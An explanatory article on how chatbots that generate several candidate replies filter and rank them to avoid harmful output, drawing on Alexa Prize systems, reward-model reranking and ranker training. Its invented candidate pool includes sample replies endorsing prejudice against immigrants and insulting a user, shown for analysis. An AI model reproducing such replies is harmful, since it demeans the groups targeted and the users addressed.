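# Ranking candidate replies to keep dialogue systems from saying harmful things

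## How a dialogue system produces several replies and picks one

An open-domain dialogue system, or chatbot, converses on any subject the user brings up. Many such systems generate several candidate replies to each user message. A separate trained model, the ranker, scores each candidate based on the conversation so far, and the system sends only the one with the highest score. Engineers call this arrangement generate-and-rank and adopted it mainly to make conversations more coherent and engaging. It also matters for safety, because the system can avoid sending an offensive reply if the ranker scores another candidate higher.

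Cho, Shbita and colleagues (2021) built a chatbot at the University of Southern California and claimed in *Viola* that human labels collected to train its ranker "can indirectly steer it away from choosing problematic responses". Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how the chatbot works and of the competition they built it for.

### The Alexa Prize

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize in September 2016. In this competition, university teams build "socialbots", open-domain chatbots that run on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. They aim for a coherent, engaging 20-minute conversation rated at least 4 out of 5. In the first round, a user who said "Alexa, let's chat" got one of the competing bots at random and did not learn which (Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2018, *Alexa Prize*). Afterwards, Alexa asked the user to rate, from one to five stars, how they felt about speaking with that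 bot again.

Nine teams, including Viola's, took part in the fourth Alexa Prize in 2021. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize*, by Hu, Liu and colleagues, reports that the highest weekly average user rating was 3.56. Viola averaged 3.32 over the semifinals. These ratings are a rough measure. When Hu and colleagues had outside evaluators rate 930 of the conversations again, the correlation with the users' ratings was only 0.207. A single rating for a whole conversation also doesn't show which sentence spoiled it.

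Bots also had to pass a certification process, which included tests with sensitive and inappropriate topics, before any customer could talk to them. Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for the 2022–23 round provide for disqualifying any bot that causes harm, and make Amazon the sole judge of what counts as harm. They also let Amazon prohibit offensive replies and suspend a bot that breaks the prohibition.

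### One turn, from microphone to loudspeaker

Amazon's speech recogniser converted what the user said to Viola into text without punctuation. One component checked whether the user wanted to end the conversation. If not, a set of small language tools restored the punctuation, picked out names and key nouns, classified the user's intent and fetched facts about whatever the user had mentioned.

The dialogue manager, the program that controls the flow of the conversation, then called the response generators. A response generator is any component that proposes a reply to the current turn. It can be a neural model that composes text word by word, a retrieval system that looks up an existing sentence, or a set of templates with gaps to fill. By default, Viola called every available generator. Two neural generators had a one-second deadline, and the system ignored any reply they returned after that.

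Next, a series of checks removed repetitive, garbled or offensive proposals. The remaining replies formed the candidate pool. Viola's ranker, a type of neural network called a poly-encoder, scored each of them given the conversation history, and Amazon's text-to-speech service read out the highest-scoring reply.

Viola skipped the ranker on some turns. If the intent classifier recognised a request for medical, legal or financial advice, or a sign of distress, Viola gave a prepared answer. If an offensiveness classifier scored the user's remark above a set threshold, Viola replied with a prepared statement of discomfort. Predefined conversation flows for subjects such as films and sport could also override the default.

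Cho and colleagues reduced the design to two requirements, that at least one candidate is good and that the ranker can find it. The first requirement is not always met. For *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022) had annotators mark every candidate from a similar Amazon system as appropriate if it was relevant to the conversation and consistent with the bot's earlier replies. In their training data, 8,871 turns had no appropriate candidate and 8,046 had at least one, so on more than half of the turns even a perfect ranker could only have picked the least bad reply. In the test data the share was under a fifth. That gap is odd for a random split, and the true rate is unknown. Hedayatnia and colleagues dropped the turns without an appropriate reply from their experiments because they assumed the selector must always choose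 something.

### Why builders did not rely on one model

In 2021, no single model was good at every kind of conversation. Researchers had trained models to be empathetic, engaging, or well informed, but had little success combining these skills, as Cho and colleagues note. Systems built on hand-written templates produced natural sentences because a person had written them, but each new topic required more writing, and users do not keep to a fixed list of topics.

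Combining generators was one way to avoid both problems. In a sample conversation between Viola and its developers, a neural model trained on improvised theatre answered a question about whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer. Two turns later, a question-answering service gave the age of Neymar, another player. Neither component would have answered the other's question well.

Designers then have to decide which generator's reply to use, and the obvious way is to write rules. In the system that Hedayatnia and colleagues used to collect their data, for example, a mention of a film triggered the film templates. If no template applied, the system used a neural model, which produced the replies for almost half of all turns. Rules are manageable with a handful of generators, but designers must decide when each new generator should give way to each of the others, and a dozen generators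 already make 66 pairs. Hedayatnia and colleagues call such rule systems "cumbersome to maintain" as generators multiply. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) gives the same reason for supplying a trained ranker to every team in the fifth round. A trained ranker needs no rule for each pair of generators because it scores every reply regardless of which one produced it.

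Hu and colleagues report that by the fourth round, every team used the generate-and-rank design, generating several candidate replies and selecting one. Of the seven teams whose selection method they describe, one used rules and six had tried trained rankers.

### An invented pool of seven candidates

Cho and colleagues observed many users who talked to socialbots solely to make them say problematic things. In an invented example, such a user says, "immigrants are just lazy, you think so too, right". The remark contains no swear word, and we can suppose that it gets past the classifier that checks what users say. The system produces seven candidate replies, about as many as Viola had left per turn after its checks (60,281 candidates over 8,357 turns in the conversations that its developers selected for labelling). Suppose for now that these seven have not been filtered.

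| Candidate | Invented reply | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Yes, I think you're right. Some people were just never taught to work." | Polite agreement, no rude word |
| B | "Only an idiot would say that." | Insult, aimed at the user |
| C | "I'd rather not get into that. Have you seen any good films lately?" | Deflection |
| D | "I'm not sure that's fair. Plenty of them work very long hours." | Mild disagreement |
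| E | "Did you know that an octopus has three hearts?" | Off-topic remark |
| F | "Interesting! What makes you say that?" | Invitation to go on |
| G | "My wife and I were saying the same thing over dinner." | Agreement, with a private life the bot does not have |

A problematic reply is any reply the developers would not want the system to give. Harmful replies are the problematic ones that offend, endorse abuse, or give dangerous advice or help. A, B and G are harmful. E is problematic only because it is useless. F is debatable, since it endorses nothing but cheerfully asks for more. Most developers would accept both C and D, though they might disagree about which is better. Cho and colleagues say there is no single right answer to how a bot should talk to hostile users.

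The distinction matters for the evidence because a ranker could become very good at avoiding E without becoming any better at avoiding A. It may even become worse at avoiding A, which is fluent, friendly and on topic, and answers the user's question. A ranker trained to find good conversation is likely to score those qualities highly.

### Where developers can stop a bad reply

Developers can try to stop candidate A in the generator, with a filter, or in the choice among candidates.

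Changing the generator means making it produce A rarely or never, for instance by removing offensive exchanges from its training data. Viola's developers amended the training data of their neural generators, but only where they controlled it. Amazon supplied some of the generators as ready-made services, and the team did not know exactly what data the main one had been trained on.

A filter is a rule or classifier that removes a reply when it crosses a fixed threshold, regardless of the other candidates. The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It would catch B, because of "idiot", and let A through. Khatri and colleagues ran into the limits of such lists in the first round, when they sorted inappropriate replies into six overlapping classes: profanity, sexual replies, racially offensive replies, hate speech, insults and violent replies. A broad list flagged too many innocent sentences,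 and a narrow one missed too much, because an inappropriate reply may not contain any listed word. The classifiers they trained instead found 90 percent of the profanity, with accuracy above 97 percent. For insults, the best accuracy was 93 percent, but at that setting the classifier found only 40 percent of them.

A filter can also remove a bad reply for an unrelated reason. Viola had a filter for replies in which the bot claimed to do human activities, such as shopping for groceries. It might well have removed G because of the dinner, regardless of the opinion G expressed. A filter can also remove every candidate, so the system needs a fallback reply, which is a safe sentence prepared in advance.

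The ranker compares candidates with each other, so it rejects candidate A whenever C or D scores higher. The advantage is that nobody has to define in advance what a polite endorsement of prejudice looks like. The drawback is that a plain ranker has no minimum score, so it always returns a reply, even when the pool contains no good ones. Without C, D and F, it would have to choose among A, an insult, a fact about octopuses and another endorsement of prejudice.

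### Best-of-N: one generator, many draws

Developers of large language models use the same scheme under another name. In best-of-N sampling, one model produces N replies to the same prompt and the system returns the reply that a reward model scores highest. A reward model is a model trained on human preferences to give a reply a single score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write x for the prompt, y₁ to y_N for the replies and r for the reward model, so that the chosen reply is

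y* = the yᵢ with the highest r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N.

Developers more commonly use a reward model to train the language model itself. Liu and colleagues point out that here it works as a reranker and leaves the language model unchanged. The N draws are the candidate pool, and the reward model ranks them, as the poly-encoder does in Viola. A larger N makes the pool more likely to contain a strong reply but, if the reward model has exploitable flaws, also more likely to contain a reply that scores higher than it should.

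Viola's candidates could be more varied than those in best-of-N. Its pool could hold a template filled with a news item, a factual answer and the output of several models with different training data. In best-of-N, all the candidates come from one model and differ only through random sampling, so they share that model's tendencies. In reply to the remark about immigrants, a model that tends to agree with its users might return five versions of A, while one trained to decline might return seven versions of C. In either case, ranking would make little difference.

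The other difference is who controls the generator. A socialbot team assembled components built by other people, some of which it could not retrain, and the ranker was one of the few parts it could train on its own labels. A company that runs best-of-N on its own language model can also train that model, possibly with the same reward model, so ranking is only one of its options. But best-of-N needs no extra training and works with almost any model, as Liu and colleagues say, so someone who can only sample from another party's model can use it too.

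The two schemes can overlap. Viola called one of Amazon's neural generators five times in parallel on each turn, because every call gave a different result, so it had five replies from the same model to choose from within its mixed pool. Two years later, teams were relying less on mixed pools. Johnston and colleagues report that all the teams in the 2023 round used large language models, and that some now relied on them for most of the conversation. GauchoChat, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, used the language model Vicuna 13B as its main generator. Its developers wrote 20 prompts, including one for sharing a personal fact and one for giving an empathetic reply. They trained a small model on user ratings to pick a prompt before Vicuna generated the reply.

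## Where the candidate replies come from

Cho and colleagues describe fourteen response generators in Viola, which fall into three types. End-to-end generators are neural models that compose a reply from the conversation alone. Knowledge-grounded generators look up a fact or news item and build a reply around it. Rule-based generators return a sentence that a person wrote in advance for a situation the system can recognise reliably. Amazon ran some of the generators as services that the team could call but not retrain.

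| Generator | Type | Material behind its replies | Amazon service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical neural generator | End-to-end | Topical-Chat (a conversation dataset) and earlier Alexa Prize conversations | Yes |
| Policy-driven neural generator | End-to-end | A neural model that plans the content and style of a reply before writing it | Yes |
| SpolinBot | End-to-end | Reddit threads, then about 68,000 exchanges in the manner of improvised theatre | No |
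| BlenderBot | End-to-end | Three datasets of empathetic, well-informed and personal conversation | No |
| Two further models | End-to-end | Reddit threads, then Viola's own conversations, some with rewritten replies | No |
| Question answering | Knowledge-grounded | Evi, the service that answers factual questions on Alexa devices | Yes |
| Variants of the two Amazon neural generators | Knowledge-grounded | As above, plus retrieved text about whatever the user mentioned | Yes |
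| News and opinion templates | Knowledge-grounded | Headings of recent Reddit posts | No |
| Greetings, favourites, confused users, sensitive topics | Rule-based | Prepared sentences | No |

In the semifinals, BlenderBot supplied more of Viola's spoken replies than any other generator, followed by SpolinBot and Amazon's topical generator, so neural models wrote most of what users heard.

SpolinBot's training exchanges follow the "yes, and" rule of improvised theatre, by which an actor accepts what a partner has said and adds to it. This suits small talk much better than it suits a remark like "immigrants are just lazy". Cho and colleagues report no test of SpolinBot on such remarks, but a model trained to accept the user's premise is a likely source of candidate A, the polite agreement in the invented pool of seven.

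Amazon's topical generator benefited from training on real Alexa conversations, including many in which earlier teams had carefully scripted the bot's side. It handled badly transcribed speech well and seldom produced nonsense. The team called both of Amazon's neural generators several times per turn, so even a large pool could consist mostly of replies from those two models.

Among the knowledge-grounded generators, Evi treated many remarks as if they were questions and gave strange answers, so the team put a question classifier in front of it. The neural variants sometimes did not use the text they were given. The templates were more predictable, but the team wrote only the wording around an opinion taken from a Reddit user. For example, if a user mentioned a trip to Japan and China, Viola could reply that a "bot friend" had told it that Japan wanted Europe to have a stronger military presence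 in Asia. A program collected the Reddit material daily and removed profanity before storing it.

### The order of operations

Viola skipped the ranker when users asked for advice, expressed distress or made offensive remarks, and on some other turns too. It used only prepared greetings for the first few turns, and it gave a prepared answer to users who were plainly confused. Viola also followed scripted flows, the longest of which, for sport, had 46 states. If the user said something the script did not cover, Viola went back to generating and ranking replies, sometimes with only some of its generators.

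On all other turns, the candidates went through four checks before they reached the ranker:

- **Repetition.** Viola converted each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the embeddings of everything the bot had already said. It did the same for the last sentence alone.
- **Offensiveness.** A classifier called Detoxify scored the candidate, and Viola dropped it above the same threshold that it used for users' remarks.
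- **Degenerate text.** Neural models sometimes get stuck and repeat a phrase. Viola counted repeated word sequences and dropped candidates that exceeded a limit.
- **Claims to a human life.** This is the check that might have removed candidate G. Cho and colleagues hoped that the ranker would reject such replies anyway and added the check for the most frequent cases.

The order of filtering and labelling matters for the claim about problematic replies, because the team's annotators labelled only candidates that had passed the checks. The ranker's training data therefore included whatever offensive material Detoxify had missed, but little of what Detoxify had caught.

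### Time limits

Each added generator may supply the one good reply, but it also takes time to run. In the third week of March, many users gave Viola low ratings, which the team blamed mainly on slow turns. Some turns reached the 20-second limit, and the server cut the program off. By the end of the month, the team had brought every response below 10 seconds, largely by running components in parallel.

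For the two Amazon generators, it sent twice as many requests as before and moved on once half had been answered, which cut their average response time by almost half a second. Cho and colleagues found no noticeable link between speed and ratings as long as every turn took less than 10 seconds and the conversation averaged under 3.5 seconds per turn.

When Amazon's generators missed their one-second limit, the ranker had fewer replies to choose from, and the best one could have been among those missing. Time and computing costs also ruled out the larger models. Viola used a BlenderBot with 360 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) instead of the original 2.7 billion. Chi, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) also used a smaller model for Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's bot in the same round. In *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, they describe training a smaller copy of a BlenderBot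 model, with 9 decoder layers instead of 24, because the original was too slow.

### DREAM and HokieBot

Other teams filled and checked the pool differently. Kuratov, Yusupov and colleagues, in *DREAM technical report for the Alexa Prize 2019*, describe a bot from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology with more than 25 generators. Before DREAM chose a reply, several small models scored every candidate for toxicity, looked for forbidden words, estimated whether the user would end the conversation, and judged whether the reply was interesting and on topic. The selector discarded candidates that failed the checks for toxicity, forbidden words or ending the conversation, marked down repeated replies, and ranked the rest by a weighted sum of the generator's confidence and the quality scores.

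With fixed cut-offs, this works much like Viola's checks. But DREAM keeps the scores until it chooses a reply, and the team also trained a selector that took them as inputs, including seven from the toxicity classifier. Such a selector can choose a clean reply over a borderline one. Viola's ranker received only the text, without any measure of how close a candidate had come to the threshold.

DREAM also restricted the pool in advance. If the user's remark was toxic or asked for an opinion on a sensitive topic, only a few "safe mode" generators ran. Much of its material was retrieved, so the team could clean it before anyone talked to the bot. Quality and toxicity filters reduced about 2 million Reddit comments to 80,000 that one generator could use. Developers can't inspect a neural generator's replies in advance this way. In 2020, Kuratov and colleagues reported that "all generative models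 failed." The model they describe in most detail repeated and contradicted itself. A year later, Viola relied on neural generators for most of its replies.

By 2023 the neural part of the pool had grown. In *HOKIEBOT*, Shen, Qi and colleagues describe a Virginia Tech bot that, like Viola, filtered replies before ranking them, removing those that were offensive, contradictory or repetitive. It added larger language models to the generators, including Amazon's AlexaTM and Alpaca-LoRA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that ran at reduced numerical precision to answer in time. The team also kept small specialised models, which it considered faster and better at their own kind of conversation.

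HokieBot's rankers did not always give the highest scores to replies from the best generators, so the team adjusted the scores by hand. It added 0.15 for BlenderBot and 0.1 for the larger AlexaTM, and subtracted 0.25 for Amazon's topical generator. A trained ranker was supposed to make such rules for each generator unnecessary. The team also read low-rated conversations from six weeks and found improper requests that had got past the filters.

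### Pools with no good reply

A ranker cannot choose a good reply that no generator proposed. This problem is more common than Viola's average of about seven candidates per turn suggests. Cho and colleagues set aside 95 labelled conversations, with 785 bot turns, to test the ranker. Their totals imply that only one candidate remained on 297 of these turns, or 38 percent, while the other 488 had eleven on average.

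Annotators labelled 259 of the 297 lone candidates "good". That is 87 percent, compared with 51 percent in the larger pools, so many of the lone candidates were probably prepared sentences. The other 38 lone candidates were bad, and no ranker could have improved the reply on those turns, which make up about one in twenty of the test set. The published totals don't show how many of the larger pools contained only bad candidates.

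The Amazon data that Hedayatnia and colleagues collected look worse, with no appropriate candidate on 52 percent of the training turns and roughly 18 percent of the test turns. But "appropriate" meant relevant and consistent, so neither figure measures safety. Candidate A, the polite agreement about immigrants, would count as appropriate because it is relevant and contradicts nothing the bot has said. The fact about octopuses is harmless but would not count as appropriate. A pool can therefore contain safe replies but no appropriate ones, or the reverse.

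The same data are more useful as evidence that candidates fail together. Annotators accepted 18.5 percent of the training candidates, and the average pool held 5.67 of them. If each candidate had an independent 18.5 percent chance of being appropriate, the share of pools with none would be about

(1 − 0.185)^5.67 ≈ 0.31.

The real share was 52 percent. The same calculation predicts 12 percent for the test turns, but the observed figure was 18 percent. Uneven pool sizes or differences in how strict the annotators were could explain part of the gap. The rest would mean that all the generators did poorly on some of the same turns.

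### How much correlated failure matters

An invented case shows what this does to the risk of harm. Suppose that 1 percent of conversational contexts are hard, and that in a hard context each of seven candidates is harmful with probability 0.9. In all other contexts the probability is 0.01. Once the context is given, the candidates are independent of each other. The chance that all seven are harmful is then

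0.01 × 0.9⁷ + 0.99 × 0.01⁷ ≈ 0.0048,

or 0.48 percent of turns, almost all of it from the hard contexts.

Suppose an engineer knows only the average rate of harmful candidates, which is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.89 percent. If the engineer treats the seven candidates as independent, they would calculate the chance that all seven are harmful as 0.0189⁷, which is less than one in a trillion.

Chi and colleagues report that the Chirpy Cardinal bot had about 1,000 conversations a day, or 20,000 turns if we assume 20 turns per conversation. At that scale, the first calculation gives about 96 all-harmful pools a day, while the engineer's gives fewer than one every 100,000 years, even though both start from the same average rate of harmful candidates. Doubling the pool to fourteen candidates would only halve the true share of all-harmful pools, to 0.23 percent.

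The share of hard contexts can also change, because users who want a bot to say something problematic seek out such contexts. If 5 percent of turns were hard instead of 1 percent, all seven candidates would be harmful on about 2.4 percent of turns.

### Why generators fail together

One cause is shared training data. All the neural generators in the Amazon data were versions of one language model, GPT-2, trained on the same set of conversations. Viola's pool was more mixed, but three of its neural generators started from DialoGPT, a GPT-2 trained further on Reddit threads, and its news templates also quoted Reddit. Chi and colleagues warn that conversational models are especially prone to unsafe replies because their early training includes internet forums. Viola's ranker was also trained on Reddit early on, so it may have shared some of the generators' weaknesses.

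Models trained on different datasets can also have the same gap. Cho and colleagues point out that most of their training conversations took place between well-behaved people. Paid workers follow the rules because they want to be paid. Reddit does contain hostile users, but the replies they get are often not ones a socialbot should imitate. If none of the datasets contains good replies to a user who is baiting the bot, combining models trained on them will not supply any.

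All the generators also receive the same input. In one of Hedayatnia and colleagues' examples, the speech recogniser cut a user off after "tell me about". The right reply was to ask the user to repeat the question, but the system chose one that listed what the bot could say about films. A generator that treats the fragment as a complete request is unlikely to do better, however it was trained.

Newer language models still seem to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* reports that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to pick the same wrong answer. This tendency is stronger when the models share a developer or a base architecture. It is also stronger among more accurate models, so a team that replaces weak generators with strong ones may get less varied mistakes.

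*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell in perfect step. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training hardly changed the figure. The paper cites earlier work that found a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is loose because the questions differed. Neither study looked at harmful replies, but they make it hard to assume that models from different companies fail independently.

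### What a fallback reply changes

A prepared fallback reply helps because it does not come from a model that may fail in the same contexts as the others. If every pool included a fallback that was acceptable in every context, no pool would contain only harmful replies, and the 0.48 percent in the calculation would fall to zero. If the fallback were acceptable in only 95 percent of the hard contexts, the figure would fall to 0.024 percent.

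Few replies are acceptable in every conversation. "I'd rather not get into that. Have you seen any good films lately?" is a decent answer to the remark about immigrants but a terrible one to a user in distress. Chirpy Cardinal therefore had a separate script for personal troubles, in which it asked gentle questions and acknowledged the user's feelings. Chi and colleagues expected a purely neural approach to turn toxic quickly in these conversations. A reliable fallback is thus more likely to be a small set of replies with a classifier that picks among them. The classifier can make mistakes too.

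The system also has to use the fallback. If the ranker placed a harmful candidate above the fallback in half of the all-harmful pools, 0.24 percent of turns would still get a harmful reply. This could easily happen, since prepared deflections are bland and rankers learn to score engaging replies higher.

One of DREAM's generators ran on every turn as a backup, offering non-toxic facts, tips and questions from a stock of more than 8,000. Kuratov and colleagues gave its replies much lower confidence than the others so that they would not displace better ones. A backup reply could be chosen when the checks had removed the other candidates or those candidates scored poorly. But if the toxicity classifier missed seven polite endorsements of prejudice, the backup would probably rank last. Viola's "fallback" generator instead answered users who were already confused or annoyed by an earlier reply.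 Cho and colleagues do not describe what Viola did when its checks removed every candidate.

A team can instead set a minimum score and use the fallback whenever no candidate reaches it. This protects against a pool of undetected harmful replies only if the ranker scores them below the minimum.

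## How the ranker scores replies and how it is trained

The ranker's architecture affects whether a harmful reply falls below a minimum score, because it determines how closely the ranker can compare the reply with the conversation. The developers' choice of wrong replies to use as training examples has a larger effect.

### The poly-encoder, step by step

Viola's ranker contains two transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all modern language models. One processes the conversation and the other processes a candidate reply. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token.

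*Poly-encoders* (2019) introduced this design as a compromise between two older ones. A bi-encoder compresses the conversation into one vector and the reply into another, then compares the two. A cross-encoder reads the conversation and the reply together, which is often more accurate but, according to the paper, too slow for practical use. The poly-encoder encodes the two texts separately, as a bi-encoder does, but represents the conversation with several vectors because a conversation is usually much longer than a reply.

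Two operations do most of the work. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. A softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting larger weights. The ranker then scores a reply in five steps:

1. The first transformer turns the conversation into token vectors h₁ to h_T.
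2. The model has m learned vectors, called codes. Each code cᵢ produces one weighted average of the token vectors, uᵢ = Σₜ aᵢₜhₜ, where the weights aᵢₜ are the softmax of cᵢ·h₁, …, cᵢ·h_T. The conversation is now m vectors, u₁ to u_m.
3. The second transformer turns the reply into a single vector v.
4. The reply's vector determines how much each conversation vector counts. The weights w₁ to w_m are the softmax of u₁·v, …, u_m·v, and the combined conversation vector is u = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ. This is the attention step.
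5. The score is the dot product s = u·v.

Substituting step 4 into step 5 gives s = Σᵢ wᵢ(uᵢ·v). The score is therefore an average of how well the reply matches each conversation vector, and the best matches count most.

In an invented example with m = 2, candidate A, the polite agreement that immigrants are lazy, has dot products of 2 and 1 with the two conversation vectors. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so its score is 1.73. The fact about octopuses has dot products of 0.2 and 0.4 and scores 0.31. A ranks higher because it fits the remark. Its harmfulness can lower its score only if training has shaped the vectors to reflect it.

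### Models that read conversation and reply together

For their experiments at Amazon, Hedayatnia and colleagues trained a cross-encoder called BERT-Ranker. It starts from BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. The developers join the conversation and one candidate into a single text, and BERT summarises it in a vector h. The ranker then computes

p = σ(a·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

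and a and b are learned. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so p is an estimate of the probability that an annotator would accept the reply. With y = 1 for an accepted reply and y = 0 for a rejected one, training minimises −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). Rejected replies far outnumbered accepted ones, so Hedayatnia and colleagues multiplied the loss by 5.35 for accepted replies and by 0.55 for rejected ones.

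A reward model also reads the prompt and the reply together, but it learns from comparisons. Annotators see two replies to a prompt x and choose one. Liu and colleagues write y_w for the chosen reply, y_l for the other and r for the reward. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If two replies have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73 percent, and a difference of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which raises the reward of the chosen reply, y_w, relative to that of the rejected reply, y_l.

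The choice of loss affects whether a minimum score makes sense. Liu and colleagues point out that pairwise training cannot determine the level of the scores, because adding 10 to every reward leaves the differences unchanged. The poly-encoder's loss is also unaffected by adding the same amount to every score within a turn. A developer who wants a fixed minimum for such a model has to find it separately, using labelled examples. BERT-Ranker's p has a natural scale, although the value of p may still be wrong.

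| Ranker | Work for each extra candidate | Training example | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poly-encoder | Read the reply and compare it with m ready-made vectors | One right reply and several distractors | Order of the replies within a turn |
| BERT-Ranker | Read the whole conversation again along with the reply | One reply, accepted or rejected | Estimated probability of acceptance |
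| Reward model | Read prompt and reply together, usually with a larger model | Two replies to the same prompt, one preferred | Differences between replies |

For a conversation of 500 tokens and seven replies of 20 tokens each, the poly-encoder processes 500 + 7 × 20 = 640 tokens, while BERT-Ranker processes 7 × 520 = 3,640. A strictly left-to-right reward model can avoid some of this computation by processing the conversation once and reusing the result for every reply.

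Developers can also save time by giving the ranker less of the conversation. Viola's poly-encoder processed up to 1,024 tokens of it, while BERT-Ranker had a limit of 256 tokens for the conversation and reply together. Amazon's conversation evaluator, which Viola used before the poly-encoder, processed only the last two turns. A ranker with that limit would rate a cheerful reply as suitable even if the user had mentioned a bereavement five turns earlier.

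### Why distractors decide what is learned

A distractor is a wrong reply that the ranker learns to score below the right one. If the right reply has score s₊ and the distractors have scores s₁ to s_K, the poly-encoder's loss is

L = −log [ exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)) ].

With one distractor, this loss is the same as the reward model's. With several, training lowers each distractor's score in proportion to exp(s_k), so almost all of the reduction goes to the distractors that the ranker currently scores highly.

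Suppose the right reply to the remark about immigrants is candidate D, the mild disagreement, with a score of 3. The distractors are the octopus fact, at −2, and the polite agreement, at 3.5. The loss is 0.98, and training pushes the polite agreement's score down about 245 times as hard as the octopus fact's. Without the polite agreement among the distractors, the loss is only 0.007, so the ranker learns almost nothing from this example, yet it would still choose the polite agreement over the disagreement in a real conversation.

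Most dialogue datasets contain only the reply that a person gave, so developers traditionally took distractors at random from other conversations. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, point out that random replies are usually about something else, so the ranker can find the right one by checking whether it shares a subject with the conversation. Real candidates mostly do share the subject, so the ranker has to detect other faults. One of the paper's examples is a question about plans for Monday that gets the answer "Yesterday, I celebrated my daughter's wedding anniversary." A random reply can also happen to be a good answer, and training then penalises the ranker for scoring it highly.

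Researchers have tried two ways of writing harder distractors automatically. The first blanks out parts of a suitable reply and has a language model fill the gaps using an unrelated conversation as context. In one example, this turned a comment on a hotel stay into one about enjoying "the marriage". The second has a model write a reply to an unrelated conversation using keywords from the original conversation.

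On a test with deliberately difficult wrong replies, a poly-encoder trained on random wrong replies ranked the right reply first 68.4 percent of the time. The first method raised this to 75.8 percent and the second to 78.8 percent. On an easier test with random wrong replies, however, the first method lowered the score from 84.9 to 82.1 percent.

Gupta and colleagues listed seven kinds of error that such distractors should cover. The list includes contradictions, wrong times and poor grammar, but not offensiveness. Training on these distractors would give a ranker many examples of replies that are on topic but incoherent, whereas candidate A is coherent.

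### Viola's two training methods

Cho and colleagues started with a poly-encoder that others had trained on Reddit and then on ConvAI2, a dataset in which two people get to know each other while playing personas described in a few sentences. The published model picks the right reply out of 20 on ConvAI2 more than 89 percent of the time, but it relies on the personas, which Viola did not have. When the team removed them from the test, accuracy fell to 66.5 percent.

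The team then trained the model further on a mix of ConvAI2 and its own conversations, in which annotators had marked each candidate reply "good" or "bad". The team tried two sources of distractors.

In "batch" training, the model processed 20 examples at a time, three from Viola and 17 from ConvAI2. For each example, the distractors were the right replies to the other 19. A Viola reply therefore competed with two good Viola replies from other turns and 17 lines typed by people in ConvAI2. The ranker could have distinguished the right reply from many of these by subject, or simply by style. The 25,744 candidates marked "bad" in the training data never appeared as distractors, so this training left out any harmful reply that annotators had marked "bad".

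In "inline" training, each good reply was paired with nine distractors drawn from the replies marked "bad" for the same turn. If there were fewer than nine, random ConvAI2 replies filled the remaining places. Training turns had an average of 3.4 bad candidates, so random replies must often have been needed. This method used more memory, but it trained the ranker on mistakes that Viola's generators had made in that conversation.

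Cho and colleagues compared the rankers by counting how often the top-ranked candidate was labeled "good" in the 488 test turns with more than one candidate.

| Ranker | Accuracy on ConvAI2 (%) | Accuracy on Viola's data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.00 | 54.86 |
| Amazon's conversation evaluator | 8.17 | 57.30 |
| Poly-encoder before further training | 66.50 | 58.19 |
| Poly-encoder, batch distractors | 70.25 | 59.07 |
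| Poly-encoder, inline distractors | 68.18 | 69.47 |

Choosing at random does well on Viola's data because about half of the candidates were good, whereas ConvAI2 has one right reply in 20. The conversation evaluator estimates whether a reply is on topic, comprehensible, interesting, engaging or erroneous. The team used the estimate of whether a reply is erroneous, and could not retrain the evaluator.

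With 488 turns, the standard error of each percentage is about two points, so the evaluator, the original poly-encoder and the batch version are hard to tell apart. Batch training gained only about four turns over the original. Inline training gained about 50 more, which is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the turns came from only 43 conversations and are not fully independent. On ConvAI2, where the wrong replies are random, the batch version did better.

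The inline ranker still chose a "bad" reply on about 149 of the 488 turns. Some of those turns may have had no good candidate. The published accuracy also counts every bad choice equally, whether it was a fact about octopuses or an endorsement of prejudice.

The live results were weaker evidence. After the team moved most of its users to the inline ranker, the seven-day average rating rose from 3.361 to 3.395 stars, but anything else that changed from one week to the next could have caused the rise. When the team tried the batch ranker on a smaller group, ratings fell, but they had begun falling a few days earlier. Cho and colleagues had warned about a previous change of ranker that such results were "not well controlled" because engineering faults had also affected ratings during the period.

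### Amazon's test of different distractors

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested the effect of distractors more directly. They trained BERT-Ranker on several versions of the same data and measured Recall@1, the share of test turns where annotators had accepted the top-ranked reply. The test candidates came from real response generators, and every test turn had at least one accepted reply.

| Distractors used in training | Accepted replies used per turn | Recall@1 |
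|---|---|---|
| Random replies from other conversations | One | 0.488 |
| Random replies, half from the same conversation | One | 0.506 |
| Accepted replies with parts rewritten by a model | One | 0.532 |
| Replies close in meaning to the accepted one | One | 0.533 |
| Replies that annotators had rejected | One | 0.628 |
| Replies that annotators had rejected | All | 0.659 |

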